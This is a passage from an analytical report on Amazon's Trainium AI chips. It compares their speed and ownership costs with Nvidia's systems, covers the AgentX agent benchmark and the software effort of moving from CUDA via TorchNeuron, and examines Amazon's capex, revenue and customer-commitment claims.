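Trainium3SR adds an SRAM-based chip for decode and is for customers who want very fast answers. Dotson reported that Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip. At the top speed, a 1,000-token answer would take less than half a second instead of 2.5 seconds. The difference matters more for software agents, which may generate many thousands of tokens before they finish a job. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 45 seconds instead of more than four minutes.

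The Ergo model uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. If each parameter takes up one byte, producing 2,200 tokens a second, one at a time, would require reading 121 terabytes a second, which is as much as 25 Trainium3 chips together can read from HBM.

A 64-chip UltraServer has more than enough bandwidth for that, but communication delays also limit its speed. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and chips that share the work have to exchange results along the way. At 2,200 tokens a second, a model with 60 layers would have 7.6 microseconds for each layer, less than the delay Amazon quotes for communication between Trainium3 chips. The new system presumably shortens that delay, produces several tokens in each pass, or does both.

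SRAM also takes up far more space than HBM for the same amount of data. The state buffers on a Trainium3 chip together hold 256 megabytes, so it would take more than 4,000 chips to hold Ergo in SRAM at one byte per parameter. A chip made mainly of SRAM would hold more, but a large model would still need many of them, so the approach is most attractive to customers who will pay extra for speed.

During prefill, Trainium3 builds a record of the prompt that the model uses to generate each new token. Because decode runs on a second chip, Trainium3 has to send the record there before decode can begin, and longer prompts mean more data to send.

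Amazon reported these speeds for its own model, and the 2,200 figure is a peak. Dotson wrote that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half Ergo's 400 tokens a second, so Trainium3 was already fast without the new chip.

### Trainium4

Amazon has raised its targets for its next chip, Trainium4. When it first announced the chip in December 2025, it promised at least six times Trainium3's speed with 4-bit numbers, three times the speed with 8-bit numbers and four times the memory bandwidth. Two months later, Carroll told Ávila that Trainium4 would have six times the processing performance, evidently using the 4-bit figure.

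The sixfold and threefold targets both describe Trainium4. Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, while Trainium4 should handle 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones. A customer who keeps using 8-bit numbers would therefore get a threefold improvement rather than the sixfold one Carroll described.

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, presented Trainium4 again in his conference speech on 1 December 2026, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. The new targets appear in EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026):

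| | Trainium3 | Target in December 2025 | Target in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.5 quadrillion operations/s | At least 6 times | 10 times (format not stated) |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5 quadrillion operations/s | 3 times | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 4 times | 5 times |
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | – | 2 times |

EconoTimes doesn't say which number format the tenfold figure refers to, but it is most likely 4-bit, since the figure replaces the sixfold target. The bandwidth target fits that reading, because a 4-bit number takes half the space of an 8-bit one, so five times the bandwidth would deliver ten times as many numbers. In that case, Trainium4 with 4-bit numbers would have about the same balance between memory bandwidth and arithmetic as Trainium3 with 8-bit numbers, and decode would still leave much of the grid idle.

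Amazon is also designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's links that other companies can build into their chips, so that Trainium and GPU servers can use the same type of rack. Patel and colleagues expected a second version of Trainium4 to use UALink, a competing industry standard, and warned that the NVLink version might take longer because it needs an extra piece of silicon.

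Amazon now plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, at least 19 months after the company first said it was working on the chip.

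## Is Trainium cheaper to use than Nvidia's chips?

Trainium3 does about twice as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in the best published test of inference, but Nvidia's newer system, Vera Rubin, appears to be cheaper than Trainium3. Customers whose software depends on CUDA also have to pay to move it to Trainium before they save anything. The specifications favour Nvidia for ordinary 16-bit training.

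### What Amazon's savings claims compare

Amazon has claimed savings of up to 40% or 50% for several years, but for different chips and compared with different alternatives. AWS advertised the first Trainium instances as up to 50% cheaper for training than its comparable instances. For Trainium2, it claimed 30 to 40% better price-performance than two of its instance types with Nvidia's H200 chip. Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars* repeats Amazon's claim at the Trainium3 launch that customers were already training and running models for 50% less than with GPU alternatives. Most customers had only just got access to Trainium3, so much of that saving must have come from earlier chips.

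A chip with 40% better price-performance does 1.4 times as much work per dollar, so the same work costs 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, as much. That is a saving of 29%, though the 40% figure is easy to misread as the saving itself. At the lower end of AWS's range, the saving is 23%. To cut a bill by 40%, a chip would have to do 1.67 times as much work per dollar.

One of Amazon's examples is Decart, an Israeli start-up whose models generate video in real time. In December 2025, Decart and AWS announced a partnership in which Decart adapted its models to Trainium3 and AWS agreed to offer them through Bedrock, its service for renting ready-made models. Amazon said Decart was generating frames four times as fast as on GPUs, at half the cost. Amazon did not name the GPU, and because Decart specialises in making models run fast, it may get better performance from a new chip than most customers would.

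AWS sets the rental price of both kinds of chip, so a customer's saving depends on AWS's pricing as well as on the hardware. AWS could make Trainium look cheaper by charging more for Nvidia's chips. A comparison of the hardware itself can start with what each chip costs to own.

### Why cost per unit of work matters more than speed

A company that serves a language model doesn't much care how many chips produce its tokens. Two slow chips are better than one fast chip if the work divides easily between them and they do the same work for less money.

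SemiAnalysis has estimated the price of a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000 and that of an Nvidia GB200 at about $53,000. Take the middle of the range, $22,500. On purchase price alone, Trainium3 breaks even if it does 22,500 ÷ 53,000, or 42%, as much work as the GB200. Suppose the GB200 does 100 units of work over its life, at $530 each:

| Work done by Trainium3 | Cost per unit | Compared with the GB200 |
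|---|---|---|
| 30 units | $750 | 42% dearer |
| 42 units | $536 | About the same |
| 50 units | $450 | 15% cheaper |
| 70 units | $321 | 39% cheaper |

At $20,000 the break-even point would be 38%, and at $25,000 it would be 47%.

Whether Trainium3 clears that bar depends on which part of the chip limits the job. The next table divides Trainium3's specifications by Nvidia's for the GB200, leaving out the higher Nvidia figures that assume half the numbers in a matrix are zero:

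| | Trainium3 | GB200 | Trainium3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2.5 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion | 25% |
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.67 quadrillion | 2.5 quadrillion | 27% |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.5 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 61% |
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 186 GB | 77% |

Trainium3 should therefore be cheaper for jobs limited by memory, such as decode, and more expensive for jobs limited by 16-bit arithmetic, such as conventional training. This comparison uses the chips' maximum rates, and real programs reach only part of them.

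### Adding power, networking and engineers' time

The purchase price alone overstates the cheaper chip's advantage, because both chips also need rack space, electricity, cooling and network connections. If these cost another $15,000 over the life of either chip, Trainium3 would cost $37,500 in all and the GB200 $68,000, and the break-even point would rise from 42% to 55%.

Electricity is the smaller part of this cost. If a chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $5,300 over five years. Buildings, cooling and networking account for much of the rest. A customer who needs two Trainium3 chips to replace one GPU also needs space and connections for both.

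SemiAnalysis estimates the GB200's total cost of ownership for a large cloud company at $1.86 an hour, according to *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, a page of its online test results. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) gives the firm's estimate for Trainium3 as $1.05. At those costs, Trainium3 breaks even at 56% of the GB200's output. Its memory bandwidth, at 61% of the GB200's, is still enough for that, but its 8-bit arithmetic speed, at 50%, no longer is.

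Trainium3 is cheap to own partly because Amazon pays less profit to other companies. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia typically keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products. Annapurna bargains hard with its design partners, and for most Trainium3 chips it buys the components itself instead of paying its partner Alchip to do so. It also mounts the chip on an organic base, which costs much less than a silicon one.

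Amazon also saves on maintenance. Patel and colleagues reported that some Trainium3 racks would have a spare switch tray, so that technicians could replace a faulty one while the machine kept working. On Nvidia's comparable racks, the operator first has to move all the work elsewhere. Patel's team attributed the difference to the fact that Amazon operates its own machines and so bears the cost of every interruption.

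Engineers' time is harder to include because it doesn't grow with the number of chips. Suppose that moving to Trainium takes ten engineers six months, at $25,000 a month each, and then cuts the company's computing bill by 30%. The move costs $1.5 million whether the company rents ten chips or ten thousand:

| Monthly spending on GPUs | Monthly saving after the move | Time to recover $1.5 million |
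|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $6,000 | 21 years |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | 25 months |
| $1 million | $300,000 | 5 months |
| $10 million | $3 million | 2 weeks |

The smallest company would need new chips long before it recovered the cost of switching. This is a large part of why Trainium has appealed mainly to companies with very large computing bills, and why Amazon has been working on software that makes switching cheaper.

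### A test with real coding agents

SemiAnalysis tested Trainium3 in November 2026 with AgentX, a benchmark that imitates the work of AI coding agents. Older tests send the chip prompts of a fixed length, often 8,000 tokens, and ask for about 1,000 in return. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argued in *AgentX* that these tests no longer resemble real use. An agent works in many turns. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next, and each turn adds to the text the model has to take into account.

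AgentX therefore replays recorded sessions. According to Faisal, the first set came from 393 sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had agreed to share. The median request contained about 142,000 tokens of input and produced 444 tokens of output. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent started other agents to help.

Most of that input repeats previous turns, which the server keeps a record of in a cache. Quilici and colleagues reported that more than 95% of the input could come from this cache. For the median request, the chip would have to process fewer than about 7,100 new tokens before it began to answer. The test therefore depends heavily on how fast a system can store, find and move cached data, as well as on arithmetic.

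The model was GLM-5.2/5.3, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran with 4-bit numbers on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Chen and colleagues identify the Amazon machine as "Trainium 3 PDS", the suppliers' codename for the air-cooled, 64-chip UltraServer. Faisal described the tested machine as having up to 144 chips, but that number applies to the liquid-cooled version.

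Operators can run any of these systems in different ways. If a server handles many users at once, it produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for each token. SemiAnalysis therefore compares systems at the same speed per user, counting the speed that at least nine users in ten receive. Faisal reported how many times as much work per dollar Trainium3 did as the GB300. Multiplying each result by the ratio of the two chips' hourly costs, $1.05 to $2.31, gives the output per chip:

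| Tokens per second for each user | Work per dollar, against GB300 | Output per chip, against GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 times | 90% |
| About 190 | 2.18 times | 99% |
| About 250 | 2.28 times | 104% |
| About 350 | 2.01 times | 91% |

Trainium3 roughly matched the GB300 chip for chip, so nearly all of its advantage came from its lower cost. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) doesn't say what the 4% measures, but it fits the output per chip at 250 tokens a second in the last column.

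SemiAnalysis puts the GB300's cost at 5 cents per million tokens when each user gets 181 tokens per second. A 2.18-fold cost advantage would reduce that to about 2.3 cents. These figures count every input token, most of which are read cheaply from the cache, so they are much lower than the cost of a million tokens of new text.

Trainium3's strong performance per chip is surprising given its specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* puts its 8-bit speed at nearly half that of Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, and the Nvidia chip's memory is also about 60% faster. A GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, and matching their 8-bit arithmetic takes 144 Trainium3 chips. At SemiAnalysis's figures, those 144 chips cost $151 an hour and the 72 GPUs cost $166. If peak 8-bit arithmetic were all that mattered, Trainium3 would be only 9% cheaper.

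Faisal reported that SemiAnalysis credited the way Amazon spread the model's experts over many chips. Trainium3's ability to reach full memory speed with small transfers probably helped too. The GB300's software may also still leave much of that chip's capacity unused on this kind of work. Quilici and colleagues counted more than 70 changes that developers had made to open-source serving software using AgentX as a guide, so all the chips' scores are likely to keep changing.

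### How far to trust the result

Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself, and Annapurna engineers helped SemiAnalysis validate its experiments. This makes the result less independent than if an outside team had rented the machines and tuned them alone. But suppliers often take part in benchmarks like this, and Nvidia and AMD staff also contributed to AgentX. Quilici and colleagues publish the test's code, settings and logs, which makes it harder to hide a flattering set-up.

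Faisal reported that SemiAnalysis labelled the numbers an "official preview" that might change as validation continued. On 4 December, Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis repeated that Trainium3 gave better performance per dollar than the GB300 and concluded that Amazon had "finally proven itself". They were referring to the same test, so this is not a second confirmation.

The ownership costs matter as much as the speeds, and these costs are estimates. If Trainium3 cost $1.40 an hour instead of $1.05, its best result would fall from 2.28 times the GB300's work per dollar to 1.71 times. Trainium3's ownership cost would have to reach about $2.39 an hour for the two chips to do equal work per dollar at that speed.

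More importantly for customers, these are the cloud company's costs. Someone who rents Trainium3 pays AWS's price, which includes AWS's profit. The test is good evidence that Amazon can serve this model more cheaply with its own chip than with a GB300, but customers benefit only as far as AWS passes the saving on.

### The slow first token

Trainium3 did worse than the GB300 on time to first token, the delay between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. At peak performance, 90% of requests got their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3, according to EconoTimes.

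An extra 2.7 seconds matters little to a person waiting for a long answer, but agents make many short requests, and each one can add that delay. At 250 tokens a second, the median answer of 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds to generate, so a slow start can take longer than the answer. An agent that faced the full 2.7-second difference on 50 steps in a row would finish more than two minutes later. These figures describe the slow end of the range, and most requests start sooner.

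Chen and colleagues still considered Trainium3 "very competitive" in total time per request, but saw room for improvement in the delay before the first token. That delay depends largely on how quickly the system retrieves the cached record and processes the new part of the prompt. Processing the new part, called prefill, relies on arithmetic, where Trainium3 is weakest against Nvidia. Better software could probably shorten the delay, but it cannot raise the chip's peak speed.

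### Nvidia's newer system

Nvidia released a better system than the GB300, Vera Rubin, in 2026. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 beat every other accelerator except Vera Rubin on performance per dollar. Faisal reported that Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard showed Vera Rubin producing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

If that figure holds across the range, Vera Rubin would do about 6.5 to 7.5 times as much work per dollar as the GB300. Nvidia advertises a much larger gain, with token costs up to 35 times lower than the GB300's for coding agents (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The larger number probably comes from a speed per user at which the GB300 can serve very few people at once, so its cost per token rises sharply. A buyer who didn't need that speed would gain less.

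Koparkar also reported up to 30 times as much work per megawatt, which can matter more than the price of the chips. A cloud company that cannot get a larger grid connection can only earn more by doing more work with the power it has, so it may prefer an expensive chip that uses less electricity per token.

Trainium3 has to compete with Vera Rubin until Trainium4 arrives. By Nvidia's figures, Trainium4 would need to do more than three times as much work per dollar as Trainium3 to match Vera Rubin. Amazon is targeting a larger increase than that in speed, but it has not published the chip's cost. Nvidia will presumably have newer chips by then.

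Trainium3 can still be worth using in the meantime. Few customers can get as many of Nvidia's newest systems as they want, and many will keep renting GB200s and GB300s for years.

### Why CUDA code is costly to move

Most AI developers use PyTorch, an open-source framework, instead of writing CUDA code directly. In PyTorch, one short line can multiply two matrices. To run that line, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that does the multiplication on the chip. Nvidia's GPUs have fast, well-tested kernels for almost every common operation.

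Switching to Trainium is harder for a developer who has written custom kernels. Suppose a model multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and then applies a simple function to the result. At its peak 8-bit rate, Trainium3 would need about 55 microseconds for the multiplication. Writing the 16-bit result to main memory and reading it back for the next step would take another 14 microseconds. A custom kernel can avoid most of that extra time by applying the function while the numbers are still in the chip's fast memory. The same method works on a GPU, and a company that spends millions on computing has good reason to write many such kernels.

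A kernel written in CUDA won't run on Trainium. It is written for the GPU's threads and memory, while Trainium works on tiles, so a programmer usually has to redesign the kernel instead of translating it line by line.

After porting the code, engineers have to check its results. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so a correct port rarely gives exactly the same output. Engineers have to decide whether a small difference is harmless rounding or a bug that will spoil a training run weeks later. They also have to find out why the new version is slow, learn new debugging tools and, if the company keeps its GPUs, maintain two versions of the code.

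Patel and colleagues argued that CUDA's main protection is the millions of outside developers who add to it. A researcher who publishes a new method usually publishes code that runs on Nvidia's chips. Anyone with a GPU can try it that day, while a Trainium user may have to port it first. Amazon can hire more engineers to work on Neuron, but not as many as the developers who add to CUDA.

### TorchNeuron

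Amazon's main answer is TorchNeuron, software that connects PyTorch to Trainium. *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon opened it to all developers as a public beta in October 2026. According to *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium* (Cheng, 2026), Amazon released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so other companies can use and change it freely.

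In the simplest case, a developer changes the program's device name from "cuda" to "neuron". Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026) described this as a single configuration change, with no rewriting. *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool* (Woollacott, 2026) more cautiously described it as "minimal modification". Both can be right, since a program that uses only standard PyTorch operations needs much less work than one full of custom kernels.

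The old route was much more awkward. It relied on PyTorch/XLA, which records operations and runs them together later, rather than running each one when the program reaches it. Developers had to mark in the training code where each batch of work ended, and an error could appear far from the line that caused it.

TorchNeuron supports PyTorch's eager mode, in which the chip carries out each operation immediately. A researcher can stop after any line and check the numbers to find a mistake. Once the program works, PyTorch's compiler can combine operations to make it faster.

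Chen and Patel also point out that the old route didn't support PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among many chips, so users had to learn a separate set. They wrote that adding special markers throughout existing research code had put off people who tried it. TorchNeuron works with the standard tools, so a team can keep much of its training code unchanged.

Even with TorchNeuron, developers still have to port custom kernels. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026), from a small analysis site, lists those kernels, gaps in the beta's compatibility and operating costs as the remaining obstacles. Once a program runs, it also has to be tuned. Deepgram, which makes speech-recognition software, reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium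 Chips* (2026).

### Programming the chip directly

Developers who want more speed than TorchNeuron gives them can write their own kernels with the Neuron Kernel Interface, or NKI. They decide which tile of data to load into the fast memory, which engine works on it and when to store the result. This is the closest equivalent on Trainium to writing a CUDA kernel, and it gives an expert a good deal of control over the hardware.

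Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic serves its models on Trainium with its own inference software and that all of its kernels are custom NKI code. Few other companies have engineers who can write such software, or a computing bill large enough to justify it. Anthropic's success with the chip is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would achieve.

Neuron can present Trainium3's eight cores separately, in pairs or as one large processor. Expert kernel programmers prefer the first two options because they allow finer control. Most researchers prefer one large processor, as they have with a GPU, because they don't have to divide each step among the cores themselves. Patel and colleagues wrote that Trainium3 launched with only the first two options and that AWS didn't plan to support the third until the middle of 2026.

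Amazon also planned to publish the compiler for NKI and its libraries of ready-made kernels, and later more of the software underneath. Outside developers could then fix faults and share improvements without waiting for AWS. Amazon hopes this will build a community like Nvidia's, though it is starting many years later.

### How AI coding agents change the cost

AI agents now do part of the work that made switching so expensive. Chen and Patel credited the agents with helping the Neuron team make rapid progress. Agents also drove Amazon's evaluation of TorchNeuron, according to Hundt's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026).

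Porting a kernel suits an agent because it can check its work against the original. The agent can write a Trainium version, run both on the same inputs, compare the outputs and measure the time. If the new kernel is wrong or slow, it tries again. It can do this hundreds of times, and a person needs to look only at the versions that pass.

The tests have to be good, though. A kernel can pass tests on common matrix sizes but fail on an unusual one, or lose a little accuracy that matters only over a long training run. An engineer still has to choose the test inputs and decide how much numerical error to accept.

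In the earlier example, the move cost $1.5 million. If agents cut that to $150,000, a company that spends $200,000 a month on GPUs would recover the money in two and a half months instead of 25. Many more customers would then find Trainium worth trying. But cheaper porting would also help Google's and AMD's chips, and would make it easier for customers to leave Trainium for Nvidia.

### Training on Trainium3

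Chen and Patel's training review, published in October 2026, is the most detailed outside account of the new software. The SemiAnalysis team ran Trainium3 racks with TorchNeuron and TorchTitan, a standard PyTorch program for training large models. They encountered a couple of bugs but liked the direction of Amazon's work.

They were especially impressed by Neuron Explorer, which displays the profiler's record of what each part of the chip is doing. They called it "way better" than Nvidia's and AMD's equivalents. A good profiler is useful on Trainium because software handles so much of the planning. If the grid was idle, the developer can see whether it was waiting for memory, another engine or another chip, and fix the cause.

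Although the reviewers otherwise praised the software, they still concluded overall that it is "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". A few weeks of testing can show that common tasks work, but in a mature ecosystem, thousands of users have also run into the rare problems and published the answers. Researchers who try a new model structure every week encounter those rare problems often.

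Trainium3's arithmetic also costs more than the GB200's for developers who train with 16-bit numbers. Its peak rate is 27% of the GB200's, and it needs 56% to break even on SemiAnalysis's ownership costs. If Trainium3 sustained 60% of its peak, the rate AWS gave for hand-tuned code, and the GB200 sustained only 40% of its own, Trainium3 would do 40% as much work as the GB200, still short of the 56% it needs. AWS could make up the difference by renting out Trainium3 at a lower profit, but the hardware would still cost more for the same work.

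Training with 8-bit numbers narrows the gap. If the chips sustained those same shares of their 8-bit maximums, Trainium3 would do about 75% as much work as the GB200 and cost about a quarter less for the same training. In practice, mainly large AI companies with their own kernel engineers can do this.

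## Why does Amazon present the lab as central to its business?

In the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in, mainly because of AI. Its own chips are a large part of its case that the spending will pay off, since they are meant to make computing cheaper for AWS. Costs at AWS matter so much because it made 63% of the company's operating income in the third quarter, on 23% of its sales (Amazon, 2026).

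*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading that day, partly because investors were worried about the cash going into AI. Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025. The plan for 2026 was $200 billion, the figure Erlichman used in June, but Jassy raised it to $220 billion a month later.

### The economic argument

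AWS needs millions of AI chips, and Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make. If Amazon designs a chip itself, it keeps part of that difference. It also gains a second source of chips, which should help when GPUs are scarce or when it negotiates with Nvidia.

Amazon (2026) reported in the spring that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, over half of them Trainium. In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing a chip about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 2.25 million a year.

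Volume matters because a chip costs about as much to design whether the company makes ten thousand or a million. Moorhead guessed after his tour that AWS spent $1 billion a year on chip development. The table spreads that sum, and one five times as large, over different numbers of chips:

| Chips made per year | Design cost per chip at $1 billion a year | At $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
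| 100,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Amazon's volume has passed a million chips a year, so the cost of designing its own is small per chip compared with the price of a GPU. At 10,000 a year, buying from Nvidia would be much cheaper.

There is good evidence for Nvidia's margin too. If Nvidia keeps 75% of its revenue after manufacturing costs, as SemiAnalysis estimates, a $53,000 GB200 costs about $13,000 to make. The other $40,000 covers Nvidia's engineers and CUDA as well as profit. Xie and colleagues quoted Bezos's saying "your margin is my opportunity" and wrote that Amazon's competitors charge "huge markups".

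Amazon can't keep the whole margin, though. It has to pay for its own engineers and software, its suppliers take their own profits, and it has to offer customers a discount for leaving CUDA. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that Trainium2's price-performance was about 30% better than comparable GPUs', and that Trainium3's was 30 to 40% better than Trainium2's. The second improvement is much smaller than the 4.4-fold gain in speed that Amazon advertises for the UltraServer.

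There is less evidence on bargaining power. AWS and Nvidia don't publish the prices they agree on, so outsiders can't tell whether AWS has received a discount because of Trainium. A 1% discount on two million GPUs at $53,000 each would save about $1 billion. But Nvidia has little reason to cut its prices for AWS, because it can sell its chips to other buyers. Newman told Goldman that at Nvidia's conference in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, passed quickly over Amazon, Google and Microsoft and concentrated on smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Newman took this as preparation for a time when the largest cloud companies buy less.

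A second source of chips also helps with only some shortages. If Nvidia has promised its GPUs to other customers, AWS can install Trainium instead. But TSMC makes both chips, and both need high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers. DeSantis said the main challenge for Amazon's chip plans would be getting enough supply from TSMC, according to TechSpot.

### Tens of billions of dollars a year

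Jassy wrote in the letter that Trainium would save Amazon "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" (capex is capital spending). He began the sentence with "At scale, we expect", so this is a forecast and not a saving that Amazon has already made. He gave no calculation, but SemiAnalysis's price estimates allow a rough check. Suppose Amazon pays $22,500 for each Trainium3 and would otherwise buy GB200s at $53,000. The saving depends on how much of a GB200's work each Trainium3 can do:

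| Work done by one Trainium3, against a GB200 | Saving per Trainium3 | Saving on 1 million a year | Saving on 2 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 70% | $14,600 | $15 billion | $29 billion |
| 90% | $25,200 | $25 billion | $50 billion |

Jassy's forecast is therefore plausible for inference, where Trainium3 nearly matched Nvidia's GB300 chip for chip in one test. It would be far too high for ordinary 16-bit training, where Trainium3 costs more than the GB200 for the same work. The estimate also assumes AWS would pay full price for GPUs, though a buyer of its size may pay less.

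In the same sentence, Jassy claimed an operating margin advantage of "several hundred basis points" over using other companies' chips for inference. A hundred basis points equal one percentage point, so he meant that AWS would keep at least a few more cents of each dollar of revenue.

The two claims are consistent when the cost of the chips is spread over their working lives, which Jassy gave as five to six years. If Amazon saves $20 billion on chips in one year, its costs fall by about $4 billion in each of the next five years. That is about 2.2% of AWS's current annual revenue of $184 billion, or 220 basis points. Repeating the saving every year would increase the effect, though AWS's revenue would also be growing.

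AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% in the third quarter of 2025 to 39% a year later. Cheaper chips may have contributed, but so could price changes, staff cuts or fuller use of the servers. Jassy told investors in October that running on Amazon's own chips brought "structural cost advantages", but Millward's report of the call includes no figure for them.

Amazon also says that customers who used Graviton and Trainium saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The chips were earning roughly $6 billion a quarter, so those customers would have paid about $8 billion without them, which makes the saving about 25%. The 30% better price-performance that Amazon advertises would give a saving of 23%, so Amazon may have calculated the $2 billion by applying that advantage to its revenue. If so, the figure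 is not independent evidence that the advantage is real.

### What the revenue figures cover

Erlichman reported that Amazon's chip business was running at more than $20 billion a year. This is a run rate, so it means that recent revenue, if it continued for a full year, would exceed $20 billion. It covers Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Is Considering Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (2026) called the disclosure "a rare glimpse" of the unit's size. Amazon has changed what it counts from one announcement to the next:

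| Announced | Run rate | Chips included |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Multi-billion-dollar" | Trainium2 |
| February 2026 | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| April 2026 | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
| July 2026 | Over $25 billion | The chips business |

Adding Nitro probably accounts for part of the business's apparent doubling in the two months or so after the February figure, which came from Amazon's results for the end of 2025. According to Schultz, the chips business grew by nearly 40% in the first quarter of 2026. If that growth brought it to $20 billion, the same three families were at about $14 billion at the end of 2025.

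Customers rent Nitro only as part of a server, so Amazon has to decide how much of each server's rental to count as chip revenue. Jassy didn't explain in the letter how Amazon does this. A different method could noticeably change the total even if the business stayed the same.

Amazon reported that its chip business passed a $25 billion revenue run rate in the second quarter. The same announcement also put AWS's AI business above $25 billion, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Chip revenue excludes rented Nvidia GPUs, which count as AI revenue, but includes Graviton servers running websites, which don't. Neither figure shows how much revenue comes from Trainium.

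The round figure given for chip revenue did not rise after the third-quarter results. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) still gave $25 billion on 31 October, and the Chinese financial site 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) gave "above $25 billion" on 2 December. By then, AWS as a whole was growing at 39% a year. The chips account for roughly a seventh of its revenue.

### The hypothetical $50 billion

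Jassy also wrote that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chip business stood alone and sold this year's chips "to AWS and other third parties". Most of those sales would be to AWS, although Erlichman described the figure as the result of selling to outside customers. Amazon could not report the sales to AWS as revenue even if it made the chip business a separate, wholly owned company, because sales within a group cancel out in its accounts.

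The $50 billion is so much larger than the actual run rate because a seller receives the whole price at once, while AWS collects rent over several years. The difference is greatest when production is growing fast. Suppose a company doubles its output every year and can either sell each chip for $20,000 or rent it out for $6,000 a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
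| Revenue from selling that year's chips | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Revenue from renting out all chips so far | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |

In the third year, sales would bring in nearly twice as much as rent. Over five years, however, each rented chip earns $30,000, although the owner must also house and power it. Jassy had a fair reason to make the comparison, since companies like Nvidia report sales. But his $50 billion measures how many chips Amazon makes and what they might sell for, not the money Amazon receives.

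TechSpot estimates that revenue could reach $100 billion by late 2027, when Amazon plans to start selling Trainium to other companies. That is twice the hypothetical $50 billion, which is itself twice the $25 billion run rate.

### What customers have promised to spend

Commitments are contracts for future use, which customers will pay for over several years. Amazon's latest dollar total for Trainium commitments, given in April, was more than $225 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In October, the company said only that combined commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than twentyfold in a year, 鲍 reported. That growth figure can't be converted into dollars without the previous year's total. AWS's backlog of signed contracts for all its services was $578 billion.

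OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for most of the $225 billion. Jassy's letter mentions an OpenAI commitment of over $100 billion, and Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Both sums may include other AWS services. Spread evenly over eight to ten years, $225 billion would be about $22 billion to $28 billion a year, about as much as Amazon now earns from all its chips.

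The commitments help Amazon justify its spending, because it has to pay for land, buildings and chips long before customers pay to use them. Jassy put the delay at 6 to 24 months. By the summer, customers had reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the second-quarter call. But Amazon will get the promised money only if its customers can pay, and AI companies have to keep growing quickly to afford contracts of this size.

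### Anthropic and Project Rainier

Anthropic first tried Trainium in 2022. Hutt, then at Annapurna, told Goldman that he usually asked what a customer planned to build so his team could offer guidance. Anthropic's engineers declined and asked for the chip. They returned after a weekend with a full report of their tests, including the faults that Brown, Anthropic's co-founder, had found. Annapurna fixed the problems as testing went on, and Brown said the two companies came to discuss everything from small optimisations to the design of future chips.

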